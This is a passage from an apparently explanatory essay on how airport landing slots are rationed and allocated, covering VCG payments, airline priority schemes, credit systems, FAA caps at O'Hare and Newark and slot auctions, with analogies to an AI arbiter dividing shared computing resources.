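A *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment* makes exaggeration expensive. The winner pays the loss that its win imposes on the others, measured by their own claims. If both airlines are honest, Y wins and pays $480 for a slot worth $1,080 to it. Y would pay the same if it claimed more than $90, and would lose the slot if it claimed less than $40. If X claims $100 and wins, it must pay $1,080 for a gain worth $480, so the lie costs its airline $600.

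### How much is at stake

Delay costs rise unevenly with time. A delayed flight may lose little in the first 25 minutes and a great deal in the next five, when a group of passengers misses a connection or the aircraft can no longer get home before a night curfew. The largest estimate of what an arbiter loses by ignoring these differences comes from Gasparin, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Driven Prioritisation Process implementation and optimisation for ATFM hotspot resolution*. They simulated 1,000 shortages at Europe's 25 busiest airports, using summer 2019 traffic and standard estimates of airlines' costs. Serving flights in schedule order produced delay costs of €1.05 billion. They then compared three ways of reassigning the slots.

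| How the slots are reassigned | Change in total delay cost | Average change in an airline's delay cost | Change in missed connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible total cost | −61.5% | +676% | −50.8% |
| Lowest total cost at which no airline loses | −57% | −32.8% | −34.5% |
| Each airline sets priorities among its own flights | −34% | −4.3% | −33.9% |

The 676% increase is an average of percentages, so an airline whose costs went from €1,000 to €4,000 counts as a 300% increase, however small the airline is. Still, it shows that the cheapest plan puts the delay on airlines with a few flights that are cheap to delay. Protecting every airline from a loss reduced the savings by only 4.5 percentage points.

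An arbiter could carry out the first two plans only if it knew every airline's costs. Schummer and Abizada proved that the arbiter could not trust the airlines' reports under plans of the second kind.

Gurtner (2022), in *D5.1 First tactical model and results*, simulated an arbiter that trusted the costs airlines reported and minimized the total. The simulation, part of a European research project on trading delay between airlines called BEACON, used shortages at Paris Charles de Gaulle. When Air France, the largest airline there, switched from honest to exaggerated reports, its own savings grew and the other airlines' savings fell to zero.

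### Letting each airline rank its own flights

The arbiter can avoid judging how urgent each flight is by letting each airline compare only its own flights. American airlines do this when they swap flights among their slots. In Europe's version, the *User-Driven Prioritisation Process*, an airline gives each delayed flight a priority number, and software places its flights in its own slots in that order. If its slots are too far apart for a useful swap, the airline can instead *protect* a flight by requesting an earlier slot that it does not own. In return, it gives up its nearest slot before the requested one.

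In the six-flight timetable, airline B owns the 12:04 and 12:16 slots. Its flight B2 is due at 12:08, so B cannot swap it into the 12:04 slot, but B can still protect it.

| Flight | Due | Slot in schedule order | Slot after B protects B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| B1 | 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:16 |
| A2 | 12:04 | 12:08 | 12:04 |
| C1 | 12:06 | 12:12 | 12:12 |
| B2 | 12:08 | 12:16 | 12:08 |
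| C2 | 12:10 | 12:20 | 12:20 |

B gives up 12:04, A2 moves into it, and B2 takes the 12:08 slot A2 left. B1 falls back to 12:16. This saves B2 8 minutes but delays B1 by 12, which makes sense for B only if a minute of B2's time is worth more than one and a half minutes of B1's. B never tells anyone how much it values either flight's time. It has little reason to exaggerate B2's urgency, because protecting B2 delays its own flight B1. A2 lands four minutes earlier without A doing anything.

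Other airlines usually benefit or see no change. In the simulations by Gasparin and colleagues, protecting flights moved some other flights earlier than expected in 458 of the 1,000 shortages and pushed some later in 49. The later landings occurred when a released slot was too early for any other flight to use. They disappeared once flights could land up to five minutes before their expected arrival times, which Europe's existing system already allows.

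There is little field evidence. SESAR, the European program for modernizing air traffic control, has been developing the process since 2012. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (2019) reported that airlines were using an improved form of slot swapping and that exercises had validated priority ranking and flight protection. But Gasparin and colleagues count only three week-long simulations with real participants. These involved six airlines and three airports, and each simulation covered a limited number of flights in a single shortage. The 34% saving comes from their computer model, which assumes that every airline takes part, knows its costs exactly and uses software to choose the best priorities, whereas dispatchers in the week-long simulations chose by experience.

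The method barely helps airlines with few flights. Airlines with three or fewer flights made up 83% of the airlines in a typical shortage and bore 25% of the costs, but their costs hardly fell. An AI arbiter's principals would gain as little from the method if they had only one job each.

### Charging money

Only some kind of exchange between airlines can get Y ahead of X. Mehta and Vazirani (2013), in *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*, propose that airlines pay the FAA to "buy away" delay, flight by flight. For each flight *i*, the airline reports *c*_is, the cost of landing in slot *s*. The FAA finds the schedule with the lowest total reported cost and sets a price *p*_s for each slot so that every flight's own slot minimizes

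*p*_s + *c*_is.

In other words, no flight would rather pay the price of a different slot. Any slot with room to spare must be free.

Several sets of prices can satisfy these conditions. If the 12:20 slot costs nothing, Y's airline prefers 12:08 if it costs no more than $1,080, and X's airline prefers to wait if 12:08 costs at least $480. Any price from $480 to $1,080 therefore works. Mehta and Vazirani prove that the lowest such prices are always the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, so an airline does best by reporting a flight's costs truthfully. The FAA must charge the lowest price because, if it charged the highest, Y's own claim would set the price, and Y's airline could cut its bill from $1,080 to $492 by claiming $41 a minute.

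The proof treats each flight as a separate participant, but airlines own many flights. Suppose one airline owns flights X and Y, and a rival owns flight Z, which loses $30 for each minute of delay. All three could land at 12:08, and the slots are 12:08, 12:20 and 12:32. If both airlines report honestly, the flights land in the order Y, X, Z. The first airline pays $840 for the delay Y causes X and Z, and $360 for the delay X causes Z. It also loses $480 because X has to wait, which brings its total loss to $1,680.

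Suppose the airline claims that delay costs X nothing. The order becomes Y, Z, X. X pays nothing, and Y pays only $360. X waits 24 minutes at a true cost of $960, so the airline loses $1,320 in total. Understating the claim saves the airline $360 but raises the total cost of delay from $1,200 to $1,320. The arbiter can prevent this by charging each airline for the loss that all its flights together impose on other airlines. Lying would then cut the airline's charge from $720 to $360 but add $480 to its delay costs, leaving it $120 worse off. An AI arbiter would therefore have to know which agents belong to the same principal.

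Who receives the payment also matters. If X was due first, schedule order would have given it the 12:08 slot, so its airline now loses $480 while the FAA collects $480. If the FAA passed the money to X's airline, which seems fair, the airline could claim $89 a minute and receive $1,068 for giving up a slot worth $480 to it.

Mehta and Vazirani accept that "whoever pays gets smaller delays" and compare it to flying business class. They suggest that the FAA could use the revenue to reduce landing fees for low-budget airlines, whose passengers would wait longer in bad weather but fly more cheaply. Whether that is acceptable depends on why one party bids more than another. When two airlines have similar finances, a higher bid mostly reflects missed connections and stranded crews, but when a wealthy user of an AI service outbids a poor one, the bid may reflect little more than wealth. Nobody has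 tried the market at an airport. The airlines that fought the FAA's 2008 plan to auction leases of about ten years on New York airport slots would probably object to bidding during every storm.

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments also take a lot of computing and are hard for participants to check, because the arbiter must work out what would have happened without each participant. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) studies a simpler scheme for vehicles passing through a bottleneck. Each vehicle picks its preferred arrival period from a menu of, say, 15-minute periods. The operator then schedules the vehicles to minimize the total cost of arriving early or late, and charges each a toll that depends only on its assigned time.

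Sakai and Kawase prove that, under certain conditions, the most a vehicle can gain by misreporting shrinks with the square of the period's length, so halving the period cuts that maximum to a quarter. The loss of efficiency shrinks at the same rate. They also simulated 720 vehicles at a bottleneck that lets through three every two minutes.

| Length of period | Most a vehicle can gain by misreporting, relative to its average cost | Extra cost of the schedule |
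|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | under 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 15 minutes | under 1% | 1.5% |

With 30-minute periods, the extra cost rose to 6.1%. The toll is necessary at any period length, because without it some gain from misreporting always remains. For example, a vehicle scheduled 20 minutes too early could ask for a later period. The toll makes the more popular time cost more, which cancels nearly all of the gain.

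This is encouraging for an AI arbiter that offers a menu of start times, but the scheme reveals only when each vehicle wants to arrive. It assumes that being ten minutes late hurts every vehicle equally, so it cannot distinguish X's $40 from Y's $90. It also assumes that no single vehicle can affect the toll, which would be a poor description of United at Denver.

### Paying with credits

If wealth should not decide who gets priority, the arbiter can issue credits and bar participants from buying or selling them. An airline earns credits by accepting delay on a flight it cares little about, and can spend them when a later flight is urgent. Small operators can benefit from this. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of BEACON, an airline with few flights may hold a slot that is valuable to another company, and could give it up for compensation.

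In the credit system that Gurtner tested, an airline describes each flight with two numbers. The *margin* is how long the flight can wait at no cost, and the *jump* is the cost of waiting any longer. Each flight gets a standard jump for free. Claiming a different one changes the airline's balance by

(claimed jump − standard jump) × price.

In the version Gurtner settled on, the standard jump is €90 and the price is 0.01 credits per euro. If the losses in the example were in euros, claiming Y's true loss of 1,080 would use 9.9 credits, and claiming X's loss of 480 would use 3.9. An airline that said X could wait at no cost would earn 0.9 credits. The arbiter then minimizes the total claimed cost.

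An airline that expects no further shortages would spend everything it had, because leftover credits would be worthless. The expectation of another storm is what restrains it. Gurtner works out the best amount to spend, *c*, for an airline that holds *C* credits and looks only one shortage ahead:

*c* = *C*/2 + (1/2*a*) log(*J*/*J*′) − (1/2*a*) log *B*.

*J* is the loss at stake today, *J*′ is the loss at stake next time, and *a* measures how quickly credits reduce the expected loss. *B*, which is less than one, discounts the future. If the stakes are equal and the future matters as much as the present, the airline spends half its credits. It spends more if today's flight is more urgent or the next storm is far off. So the amount an airline spends partly reflects urgency, but it also depends on the airline's balance and how heavily it discounts the future. Unlike a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment,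 the charge doesn't depend on the loss to others, so nothing guarantees an honest claim.

Credits softened the effects of exaggeration. When Air France acted strategically, the other airlines kept most of their savings instead of losing them all. When every airline acted strategically, those other airlines' savings fell further but stayed above zero. These results may overstate how well the system works, because Air France's strategy was poor and saved it less than being honest had.

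The play was poor because a dispatcher could hardly learn from experience what difference a credit makes. When Gurtner varied the claim for one flight in one shortage, higher claims were modestly associated with shorter delays, with a correlation of −0.27. Across random flights and shortages, the correlation was only −0.038. Gurtner suggests reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, as the natural way to find better strategies. An AI arbiter's principals would have agents well suited to that, so the arbiter should expect them to exaggerate more skillfully than the players in these simulations.

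Balances are also hard to control. When the standard jump was €3,000, honest claims were usually below it, and Air France's balance grew without limit. An airline that never runs short of credits can exaggerate freely. If the standard is too low, honest airlines run out of credits and can't report a real emergency. A standard of €90 kept balances fairly steady, but Gurtner chose that figure to suit one airport's traffic. An arbiter might need to adjust it whenever traffic changed, and each adjustment would change the value of existing balances.

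According to CORDIS, BEACON concluded that exchange between airlines is unlikely to do much better than letting each airline reorder its own flights. Strategic claims, ordinary human biases and errors in airlines' estimates of their own costs severely reduced the gains. This strongly supports starting with the simpler method wherever principals have several claims each, though it doesn't help a principal with only one.

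### Equal budgets for AI agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, propose giving each user the same amount of a virtual currency. The users' AI agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and high-priority running times. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his *envy test*, the auction is fair if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

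Equal budgets prevent the wealthy from outbidding everyone, but the resulting allocation can pass the envy test and still neglect the greater need. Suppose a computing cluster offers one priority run a day for ten days. A hospital team has an urgent job every day. A student has one urgent job, on day 3, and routine work on the other days. The team and the student each have 100 credits, which they can spend only on priority runs.

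At 20 credits a run, the student and the hospital can each afford five. The student buys day 3 and four other days, and the hospital buys the other five. Every run is sold, and neither envies the other, because the hospital would gain nothing by swapping and the student would lose day 3. But five of the hospital's urgent jobs miss their runs while the student uses four runs for work that could wait.

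The bids showed that the student cared most about day 3. With equal budgets, bids reveal how each principal ranks its own claims, but not how one principal's need compares with another's, which was the question about X and Y. Letting the student save credits would free some runs for now, but if the hospital's needs are just as great next month, the student will have more credits to bid then. Equal budgets work best when the principals' needs are similar over time and differ only in when they arise.

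Giving the hospital more credits would help it, but somebody would first have to decide that it needed them more. The student would then have a reason to claim greater need too. Airlines have the same problem. If each airline had 100 credits, one with a single flight could spend all 100 on it, while one with ten flights could spend an average of 10 per flight. Gurtner notes an argument that bigger airlines need more credits to start with, but avoids the issue by starting everyone at zero. If the arbiter gave out credits per claim, principals could get more by filing claims they didn't care about.

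Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more skillfully or get more out of what they buy, so equal currency does not mean equal bargaining power. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would have no say. An arbiter could reduce the advantage of more capable agents by bidding on everyone's behalf with the same software, using priorities each person supplies, but the hospital would still have the same budget as the student.

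### Inferring urgency from past choices

An arbiter can also estimate urgency without asking, by studying principals' past trade-offs. If an airline repeatedly delays one flight to save another, the second probably matters more to it. Xiong used this approach to estimate what it would take for an airline to cancel a flight.

The method gives each option *j* open to the airline a score *U*_j, which adds up weighted features such as minutes of delay and number of cancellations. In its standard form, the probability that the airline chooses option *j* is

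exp(*U*_j) / Σ exp(*U*_k),

where the sum covers all the options. A computer finds the weights that best explain the airline's actual choices. Dividing the weight on a cancellation by the weight on a minute of delay gives the number of minutes that would make up for a cancellation.

The estimates depend heavily on which choices the researcher studies. Xiong expected airlines to protect flights with higher fares, and they did when requesting to trade a cancelled flight's slot for a better one. But in the model of cancellations generally, flights with higher average fares were more likely to be cancelled. An arbiter that relied on the second model might give the more valuable flight lower priority. Airlines were also more likely to cancel flights bound for their hubs, and less likely to cancel on routes they served infrequently. These patterns describe typical flights. Neither they nor a passenger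 count would show the arbiter that today's half-empty flight is carrying the crew for the next three departures.

Xiong's data came from 2006, when airlines had no reason to think that a cancellation would affect their future priority. If the FAA began ranking flights by inferred cost, airlines could make choices just to influence those estimates. X's airline could protect X during mild shortages, when doing so cost it little, until X's estimated cost rose from $40 a minute to more than $90. X would then get priority over Y during serious storms, and each time X's airline would gain $480 while Y's airline lost $1,080. Software agents could stage thousands of such choices with little effort, perhaps by abandoning worthless jobs to make the remaining ones look valuable.

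It is safer for an arbiter to use past choices to set the rules than to rank individual claims. For example, it could use them to set the standard jump in a credit system or to estimate how many principals have too few claims to trade among themselves. If the arbiter pools the choices of many principals and applies the result equally to all of them, a principal that stages its behavior bears all the disadvantages of doing so and gets only a small part of any benefit. A dominant airline might still find staging worthwhile, because its choices would make up much of the data.

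## Dividing season-long rights: incumbency, ordered cuts and auctions

Ration-by-schedule follows the published timetable, so whoever divides the season-long slots at a capped airport also determines much of the landing order in every storm that season. An AI arbiter that granted standing reservations on a computing cluster would have the same influence over the cluster's daily queue.

### Historic rights and the 80% rule

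*Historic rights* entitle an airline to keep a season-long slot that it held and used in the last equivalent season, so a summer slot carries over to the next summer. Under IATA's guidelines, the airline must have operated at least 80% of the flights in the series. If it falls short, the slots go into a pool, which the coordinator allots with some preference for new entrants. The FAA first set a minimum-use requirement in 1982. Airlines had been underusing slots that cost them nothing, according to the FAA's *Congestion Management Rule for John F. Kennedy International Airport and Newark Liberty* (2008).

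Airlines sell tickets months ahead, which would be hard if they had to win back every landing time each season. A flight between two capped airports needs a slot at both ends, so losing one makes the other useless for that flight. Airlines also make investments that depend on keeping their slots. Continental, KLM, Cathay Pacific and others told the FAA in 2008 that they had invested in terminals, gates, aircraft and advertising in New York because they expected to keep flying there.

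The 80% threshold gives airlines a reason to fly when they would rather not. The summer 2026 season lasted 210 days, so an airline with a daily slot had to use it on 168 of them. Suppose demand is weak and the airline wants to fly on only 148 days. If each of the 20 extra flights loses $20,000, keeping the slot costs $400,000. The airline should still fly them if the slot will bring in more than that in later seasons, and some slots are worth far more. Oman Air reportedly paid about $75 million in 2016 for one pair of slots at Heathrow. In the winter of 2021–22, Lufthansa said it would operate about 18,000 unneeded flights to protect its slots, even though the European Union had temporarily lowered the threshold to 50%. The European Commission disputed that its rules made those flights necessary.

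Regulators can suspend the requirement that airlines use their slots to keep them. AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* reports that airlines at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Reagan National may cut flights until October 2027 without losing their slots, because the facility that controls New York's airspace has only 57% of its target staff. Suspending the requirement stops airlines from flying just to keep their slots, but it also lets an airline hold a scarce slot all season without using it, even when a rival would.

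The FAA has a way to avoid this problem at Newark. Under FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), an airline may hand back up to 10% of its flights for a season, and the agency counts them as flown. The FAA may lend the freed times to other airlines, which acquire no claim to them for later seasons. An AI arbiter could lend out a research team's idle reservation on the same terms, and the team would have no reason to run dummy jobs to protect it. The borrower couldn't plan beyond the loan, so loans would suit short projects best.

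Newcomers need more than loaned slots, but a full airport has few left in its pool. The FAA tried to solve this with trading. In a 1982 experiment, airlines transferred about 190 slots in six weeks. In 1985 the agency let them buy, sell and lease slots permanently, after giving about 95% of the slots to the airlines already there. It could withdraw up to 5% by lottery for newcomers and small operators.

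The FAA later judged that trading had failed. Deals were private, so an airline that wanted to enter often didn't know that a slot was for sale, and an incumbent could choose a buyer that would not compete with it. The agency was arguing for auctions at the time, and it relied heavily on complaints from airlines that had been unable to get in. But incumbents do have an incentive to keep slots from rivals. A slot sold to a rival can reduce the seller's profits on its remaining flights, so the seller will want more than the slot alone is worth.

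### Dividing a cut at O'Hare

An arbiter that must take rights away needs a *baseline*, the record of past or planned use from which it calculates each principal's share of the cut. The FAA's April 2026 limit of 2,708 flights a day at Chicago O'Hare was 372 below what airlines had planned for peak days. O'Hare is a Level 2 airport, so airlines there have no formal historic rights, but the FAA gives priority to flights that operated as approved in the last equivalent season, which has much the same effect.

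The timetable had grown because United and American were competing for market share. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, had said in January that the airline would "add as many flights as are required to keep our gate count". The FAA quoted the remark in its *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport, Order Establishing Scheduling Limits* (2026).

That order divided the 2,708 flights in proportion to each airline's share of the approved schedules for summer 2025. The FAA explained that if it used the planned 2026 schedules instead, airlines might submit unrealistic ones to improve their bargaining position. For example, suppose airline X flew 60 flights a day last summer, airline Y flew 40, and the cap is 100.

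| Plans for this summer | X's allotment, based on last summer | X's allotment, based on plans |
|---|---|---|
| X 60, Y 40 | 60 | 60 |
| X 90, Y 40 | 60 | 69 |
| X 90, Y 60 | 60 | 60 |

If plans count, X gains nine flights by publishing 30 that it may never operate. Y can cancel that gain by inflating its own timetable, but the two airlines then have 150 flights on sale at an airport that can take 100.

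Airlines could not raise their share at O'Hare by adding flights in early 2026, because the summer 2025 record was already closed. The FAA had told them in October 2025 that it would use that season to set priorities. An airline that foresees a cap a year ahead can still add flights to the season that will become the baseline, but it has to operate them, which costs far more than publishing them. This rule would protect an AI arbiter less if its principals could easily build up a record of use with dummy jobs.

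United objected that the summer 2025 baseline did not reflect a reallocation of O'Hare's gates in October 2025. It suggested adjusting the shares to reflect the new gate assignments, or using the list of summer 2026 flights that the FAA had approved in November. It also pointed out that the FAA had used planned schedules when it cut flights at O'Hare in 2004 and at Newark in 2025. The FAA replied that gates were a matter between the airlines and the city, and that the earlier cuts had addressed existing delays, when no other baseline was practical.

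United's case was strongest for the November list, which predated the late additions. The FAA answered that it had approved those flights based on runway capacity, and had since found that taxiway construction was the tighter limit. That explains why the total had to fall, but not why each airline's share should be based on its 2025 schedule. The agency's better reason was that the race for market share had not yet had much influence on the 2025 schedules.

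Spirit, a low-fare airline, wanted the cuts to fall on the two dominant carriers. It had already reduced its O'Hare flights by about half since its summer 2024 peak. The FAA answered that a summer 2025 baseline would largely preserve the competitive status quo, but that did little to help Spirit after its earlier reductions. Foreign airlines were exempt because the law behind the order covers only domestic ones.

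Chicago's aviation department objected to the size of the cut. The FAA had proposed 2,800 flights a day in early March and 2,608 two weeks later. It settled on 2,708 after the city showed that construction would be less disruptive than in the previous summer. The aviation department also wanted the limits to end by September 1.

Both big airlines publicly welcomed the order. The Points Guy's *Chicago flight cuts coming* quotes United applauding the FAA's efforts and American saying it had enough flights to run a successful hub.

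The order was supposed to last one summer, but in July the FAA extended it to the end of October 2027 (Shepardson, *FAA extends flight cuts at Chicago O'Hare for another year*, Reuters, 2026). The agency skipped public comment, saying the extension changed nothing significant (FAA, *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport*, 2026). United has since postponed ten new O'Hare routes indefinitely (Russell, *United adds 2 San Francisco routes, indefinitely postpones Chicago expansion*, 2026). The airline warns that the caps could last until 2034 (CBS News, *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record*, 2026).

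That is plausible because the FAA imposed "temporary" limits at Kennedy in January 2008 and then extended them nine times from 2009 to 2024 (FAA, 2026). The hourly limit is still 81. An arbiter choosing a baseline for an emergency should ask whether it would accept the same shares ten years later.

### Newark and the government shutdown

The FAA began by negotiating at Newark, where runway work, equipment failures and a shortage of controllers had made the normal limit of 77 flights an hour unworkable. Over three days in May 2025, it met separately with seven airlines that each had at least ten daily arrivals and asked them to cut flights from the timetable already in operation. The resulting limit was 56 flights an hour during construction and 68 afterward, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits*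 (2025). Airlines kept their priority for the flights they gave up, so offering larger cuts did not weaken their claim for the next season. An airline that exceeded its limit risked a penalty of up to $75,000 per flight.

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, said United had 65 to 70% of Newark's flights. The group, Spirit and an association of low-fare airlines worried that cuts would weaken United's competitors. Spirit asked the FAA to bar any airline from holding more than half of the peak-hour slots, but the FAA said this would require changing regulations. The FAA also refused a request to publish each airline's cut, because the airlines had asked it to keep the figures confidential. As a result, outsiders could not directly check how evenly it had divided the cuts.

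In September 2025 the agency raised the limit to 72 and had to decide who would get the four extra flights an hour. It considered three methods:

- returning them in proportion to what each airline had given up in May;
- holding weighted lotteries;
- starting a new round of talks.

United and Delta preferred the proportional method, which United said recognized the "good citizenship" of airlines that had made concessions. Alaska wanted new talks so that it could explain its situation. The three-hour time difference limits when its long flights to the West Coast can leave. The Port Authority, which runs the airport, asked the agency to put competition ahead of proportionality.

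The FAA chose the proportional method. If one airline had given up six flights in an hour and another three, and four could be restored, the first would get back two or three and the second one or two. This makes it safer for airlines to offer concessions in a crisis. It also means an airline that had no flights to give up gets none of the restored ones, and the agency accepted no new scheduled flights.

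The U.S. Department of Transportation has since extended the Newark limits to October 30, 2027. The rate is still 36 arrivals and 36 departures an hour, according to PolicyRisk's *Newark Slot Restrictions Extended Through 2027* (2026), an automated summary of the notice.

During the government shutdown of November 2025, the FAA had no time for talks. On the evening of November 6, it ordered every airline to cut its scheduled domestic flights at 40 airports, starting with 4% the next day and rising to 10% by November 14 (AAAE, *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*, 2025). The FAA (2025) soon replaced the order with one that required only a 6% cut.

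The baseline here was each airline's current timetable, which is the baseline most open to padding. An airline with 100 flights that had inflated its timetable to 111 would still have had 100 after a 10% cut. Airlines had only a few hours' notice, so none could pad their timetables in time. If the FAA made such cuts regularly, airlines would have reason to schedule spare flights to sacrifice, as they do when an arbiter equalizes average delay. An equal percentage also treats airlines of different sizes unequally in practice. If the cut is 6%, an airline with five flights must cut either one flight, which is 20%, or none.

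### The case for auctions, and where they go wrong

All of these baselines favor whoever was already there. Many economists would auction the slots instead. The airline that expects to earn the most from a landing time will bid the most for it, and a newcomer can buy from the government without persuading a competitor to sell. A high price would also give airlines a reason to use larger aircraft, which carry more people per slot.

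The weakest part of the FAA's case for auctions is its claim that an airline that has paid for a slot will value it more than one that got it free. Once an airline has paid, the money is gone, and the best use of the slot is the same as if it had been free. The price it could get by selling should discourage it from wasting the slot, however it acquired it. So the argument for auctions depends mainly on incumbents refusing to sell to rivals, or on nobody knowing what slots are worth because deals are secret.

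Slots are also hard to auction, because an airline needs to land and take off again. Suppose a newcomer would pay $100,000 for a landing slot and a takeoff slot together, but nothing for either alone. One rival would pay $40,000 for the landing slot, and another $50,000 for the takeoff slot. The newcomer should get both, since $100,000 is more than the rivals' combined $90,000.

If the slots go on sale one after the other, the newcomer must pay about $40,000 for the landing slot before it knows what the takeoff slot will cost. If the bidding for the takeoff slot reaches $70,000, the newcomer will still buy it, because otherwise the landing slot is worthless. It will then have paid $110,000 for a pair worth $100,000. A cautious newcomer may not bid at all.

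A *combinatorial auction* removes this risk by accepting bids on packages, so that a bidder gets the whole package or pays nothing. Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin designed one in *A Combinatorial Auction Mechanism for Airport Time Slot Allocation* (1982) and tested it in laboratory experiments with people bidding for real money. The number of possible packages grows very quickly as slots are added, which makes the winning combination harder to find. An AI arbiter selling both processors and data links would need package bids to remove the same risk.

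Package bids do not stop a dominant airline from buying slots to keep others out. Suppose the airline earns $10 million a year on a route. A newcomer would earn $3 million, but its entry would lower fares and cut the dominant airline's profit to $6 million. The dominant airline will therefore pay up to $4 million for the slot, even if it leaves the slot idle, and the newcomer will drop out at $3 million. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments would not prevent this. They would charge the dominant airline the $3 million that the newcomer loses, but nothing for the higher fares passengers pay, because passengers do not bid.

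A use requirement stops the airline from leaving the slot empty, but the airline could still use it to fly a small plane on a route where it faces no competition. Limiting any one airline's holdings, as Spirit proposed at Newark, or reserving some slots for newcomers deals with the problem more directly. With either rule, the arbiter has to decide how much concentration is too much, a judgment that supporters of auctions often hope to leave to the market.

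### The New York auction plan of 2008

New York's airports had one of their worst summers for delays in 2007. The next year, the FAA proposed to cap traffic at Kennedy, Newark and LaGuardia for ten years and to auction a small share of the slots. The final rule for Kennedy and Newark set the cap at 81 scheduled flights an hour at each airport. Every airline would keep its first 20 slots and 90% of the rest. The FAA would auction the remaining 10% in equal yearly portions over five years.

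An airline with 120 slots, for example, would have lost two a year for five years, keeping 110. It could choose five of the ten to give up, and the FAA would pick the other five at random, spreading them through the day. Only seven airlines were large enough to lose any. The rule divided slots into three classes.

| | Common | Limited | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The incumbent, for the life of the rule | The incumbent, until the auction | The auction's winner |
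| Payment to the FAA | None | None | The winning bid |
| Lost if not used enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| FAA may withdraw it to reduce traffic | Yes | Yes | No |

The FAA expected to sell about 18 slots a year at each airport, enough for nine daily round trips. It hoped that the published prices would start an active resale market within five years, after which it would hold no more auctions of slots in use. Airlines could resell any slot but would have to disclose the price. The FAA wanted disclosure to end the secrecy that had undermined the earlier trading system.

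The FAA chose to exempt the auctioned slots from the use requirement, reasoning that a buyer should be secure in what it had paid for. This was a strange choice, since those were the slots a dominant airline might buy to exclude a rival. The FAA promised that the Department of Transportation would act on "clear and convincing evidence" of hoarding, but that is a demanding standard for proving an airline's motives.

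Most of the 38 parties that commented opposed the plan. The Port Authority and several trade associations feared that big airlines would outbid small ones. Others expected small cities to lose service, or complained that airlines would have to pay a second time for access they had already invested in. The FAA replied that those investments served all of an airline's flights, and that an incumbent could bid to keep its slots. Many airlines argued that an auction would not reduce delays. The FAA agreed, saying the cap would do that and the auction would decide who could fly within it. The Federal Trade Commission supported auctions, and Virgin America, a new airline, wanted more slots auctioned.

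Other objections concerned the FAA's power. The agency argued that slots were property and that a 1996 law allowed it to lease property. The Port Authority denied that slots were property at all. The Air Transport Association, which represented the big US airlines, accepted that they were property but denied that they belonged to the FAA. It also called the charge an unauthorized user fee, and some opponents called it a tax that only Congress could impose. The agency's history weakened its case. In 1985 it had said that an auction would need new legislation to deal with the proceeds, and in 2006 it had said that it had no authority to charge market prices for slots. It had also asked Congress for broader powers and had not received them.

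Opponents also argued that the law required the FAA to hand any auction proceeds to the Treasury. The agency answered that the 1996 law let it keep the money, which it planned to spend on reducing congestion around New York. It had also proposed an alternative for Kennedy, in which it would auction twice as many slots and give the proceeds to the airlines that lost them. Under that plan, an airline might have been barred from bidding for its own slots. Such a ban makes sense because an airline that both paid and received the winning bid could outbid anyone at almost no cost. But the ban could also have taken a slot from the airline that valued it most, so the FAA dropped the alternative.

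Incumbent airlines still objected when they were offered the auction proceeds. According to the FAA, the vast majority of airlines opposed any measure that would leave them with fewer slots. An arbiter that proposes to auction rights its principals already hold should probably expect the same opposition, however it plans to use the proceeds.

The legal challenges began before the rule was final. In August 2008 the FAA announced that it would sell two Newark slots on September 3. Airlines, the Air Transport Association and the Port Authority filed *bid protests*, which are formal challenges to a government sale or purchase, and the sale was put on hold. On September 30 the FAA's own dispute office ruled that the agency could lease slots by auction.

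On the same day, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion. Congress had asked whether the FAA could hold auctions and keep the money. GAO's *Federal Aviation Administration--Authority to Auction Airport Arrival and Departure Slots* (2008) found that neither the FAA's power to dispose of property nor its power to charge fees allowed it to auction slots. The FAA disagreed and published the final rule on October 10, with the first auctions planned for January.

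A federal appeals court in Washington suspended the rule on December 8, the day before it was due to take effect. In March 2009 Congress barred the Department of Transportation from auctioning slots for the rest of the fiscal year. The FAA (2009) rescinded the New York rules in October, citing the ban and the weak economy. All five sets of comments it had received supported the withdrawal.

The court's order only suspended the rule while the case continued, so it did not decide whether the FAA had the power to hold auctions. Nobody ever placed a bid, so we also don't know whether auctions would have brought in new airlines or let large ones increase their share of slots. The plan failed because of a dispute over who owned the slots and who could sell them. An AI arbiter's principals would need to settle both questions, and agree on who gets the proceeds, before the arbiter designed any bidding.

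### Reform and auctions since then

Europe still relies on incumbency. Since 1993, European Union law has let airlines keep slots that they use at least 80% of the time. In 2011 the European Commission proposed raising this threshold to 85% and letting airlines trade slots for money across the Union, but the proposal stalled. The United Kingdom kept the European system when it left the Union, and its government opened a consultation on reforming it in December 2023. Airlines at Heathrow already buy and sell slots, which is how Oman Air got its pair.

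At the end of 2015, China auctioned nine pairs of slots at Guangzhou's main airport for a total of about 550 million yuan. Airlines were willing to bid for slots in pairs, but nine pairs at one airport are too few to show how auctions affect competition.

The United States also auctioned slots in late 2011, two years after it abandoned the New York plan. Delta and US Airways wanted to exchange many slots at LaGuardia and Reagan National, and the government approved the deal on condition that they sell some to airlines with few or none at those airports. The FAA ran the sale, hid the bidders' identities and offered the slots in bundles of eight pairs. JetBlue paid about $40 million for a bundle at Reagan National and $32 million for one at LaGuardia, and the Canadian airline WestJet paid about $17.6 million for another at LaGuardia.

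This sale avoided most of the problems of 2008. The bundles were large enough to support a real schedule, dominant airlines could not bid, and the money went to the airlines giving up the slots. Delta and US Airways accepted the terms because they wanted the larger deal. An arbiter will seldom have such leverage over principals who are content with what they hold.

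## Deciding what an AI model may judge, and testing it

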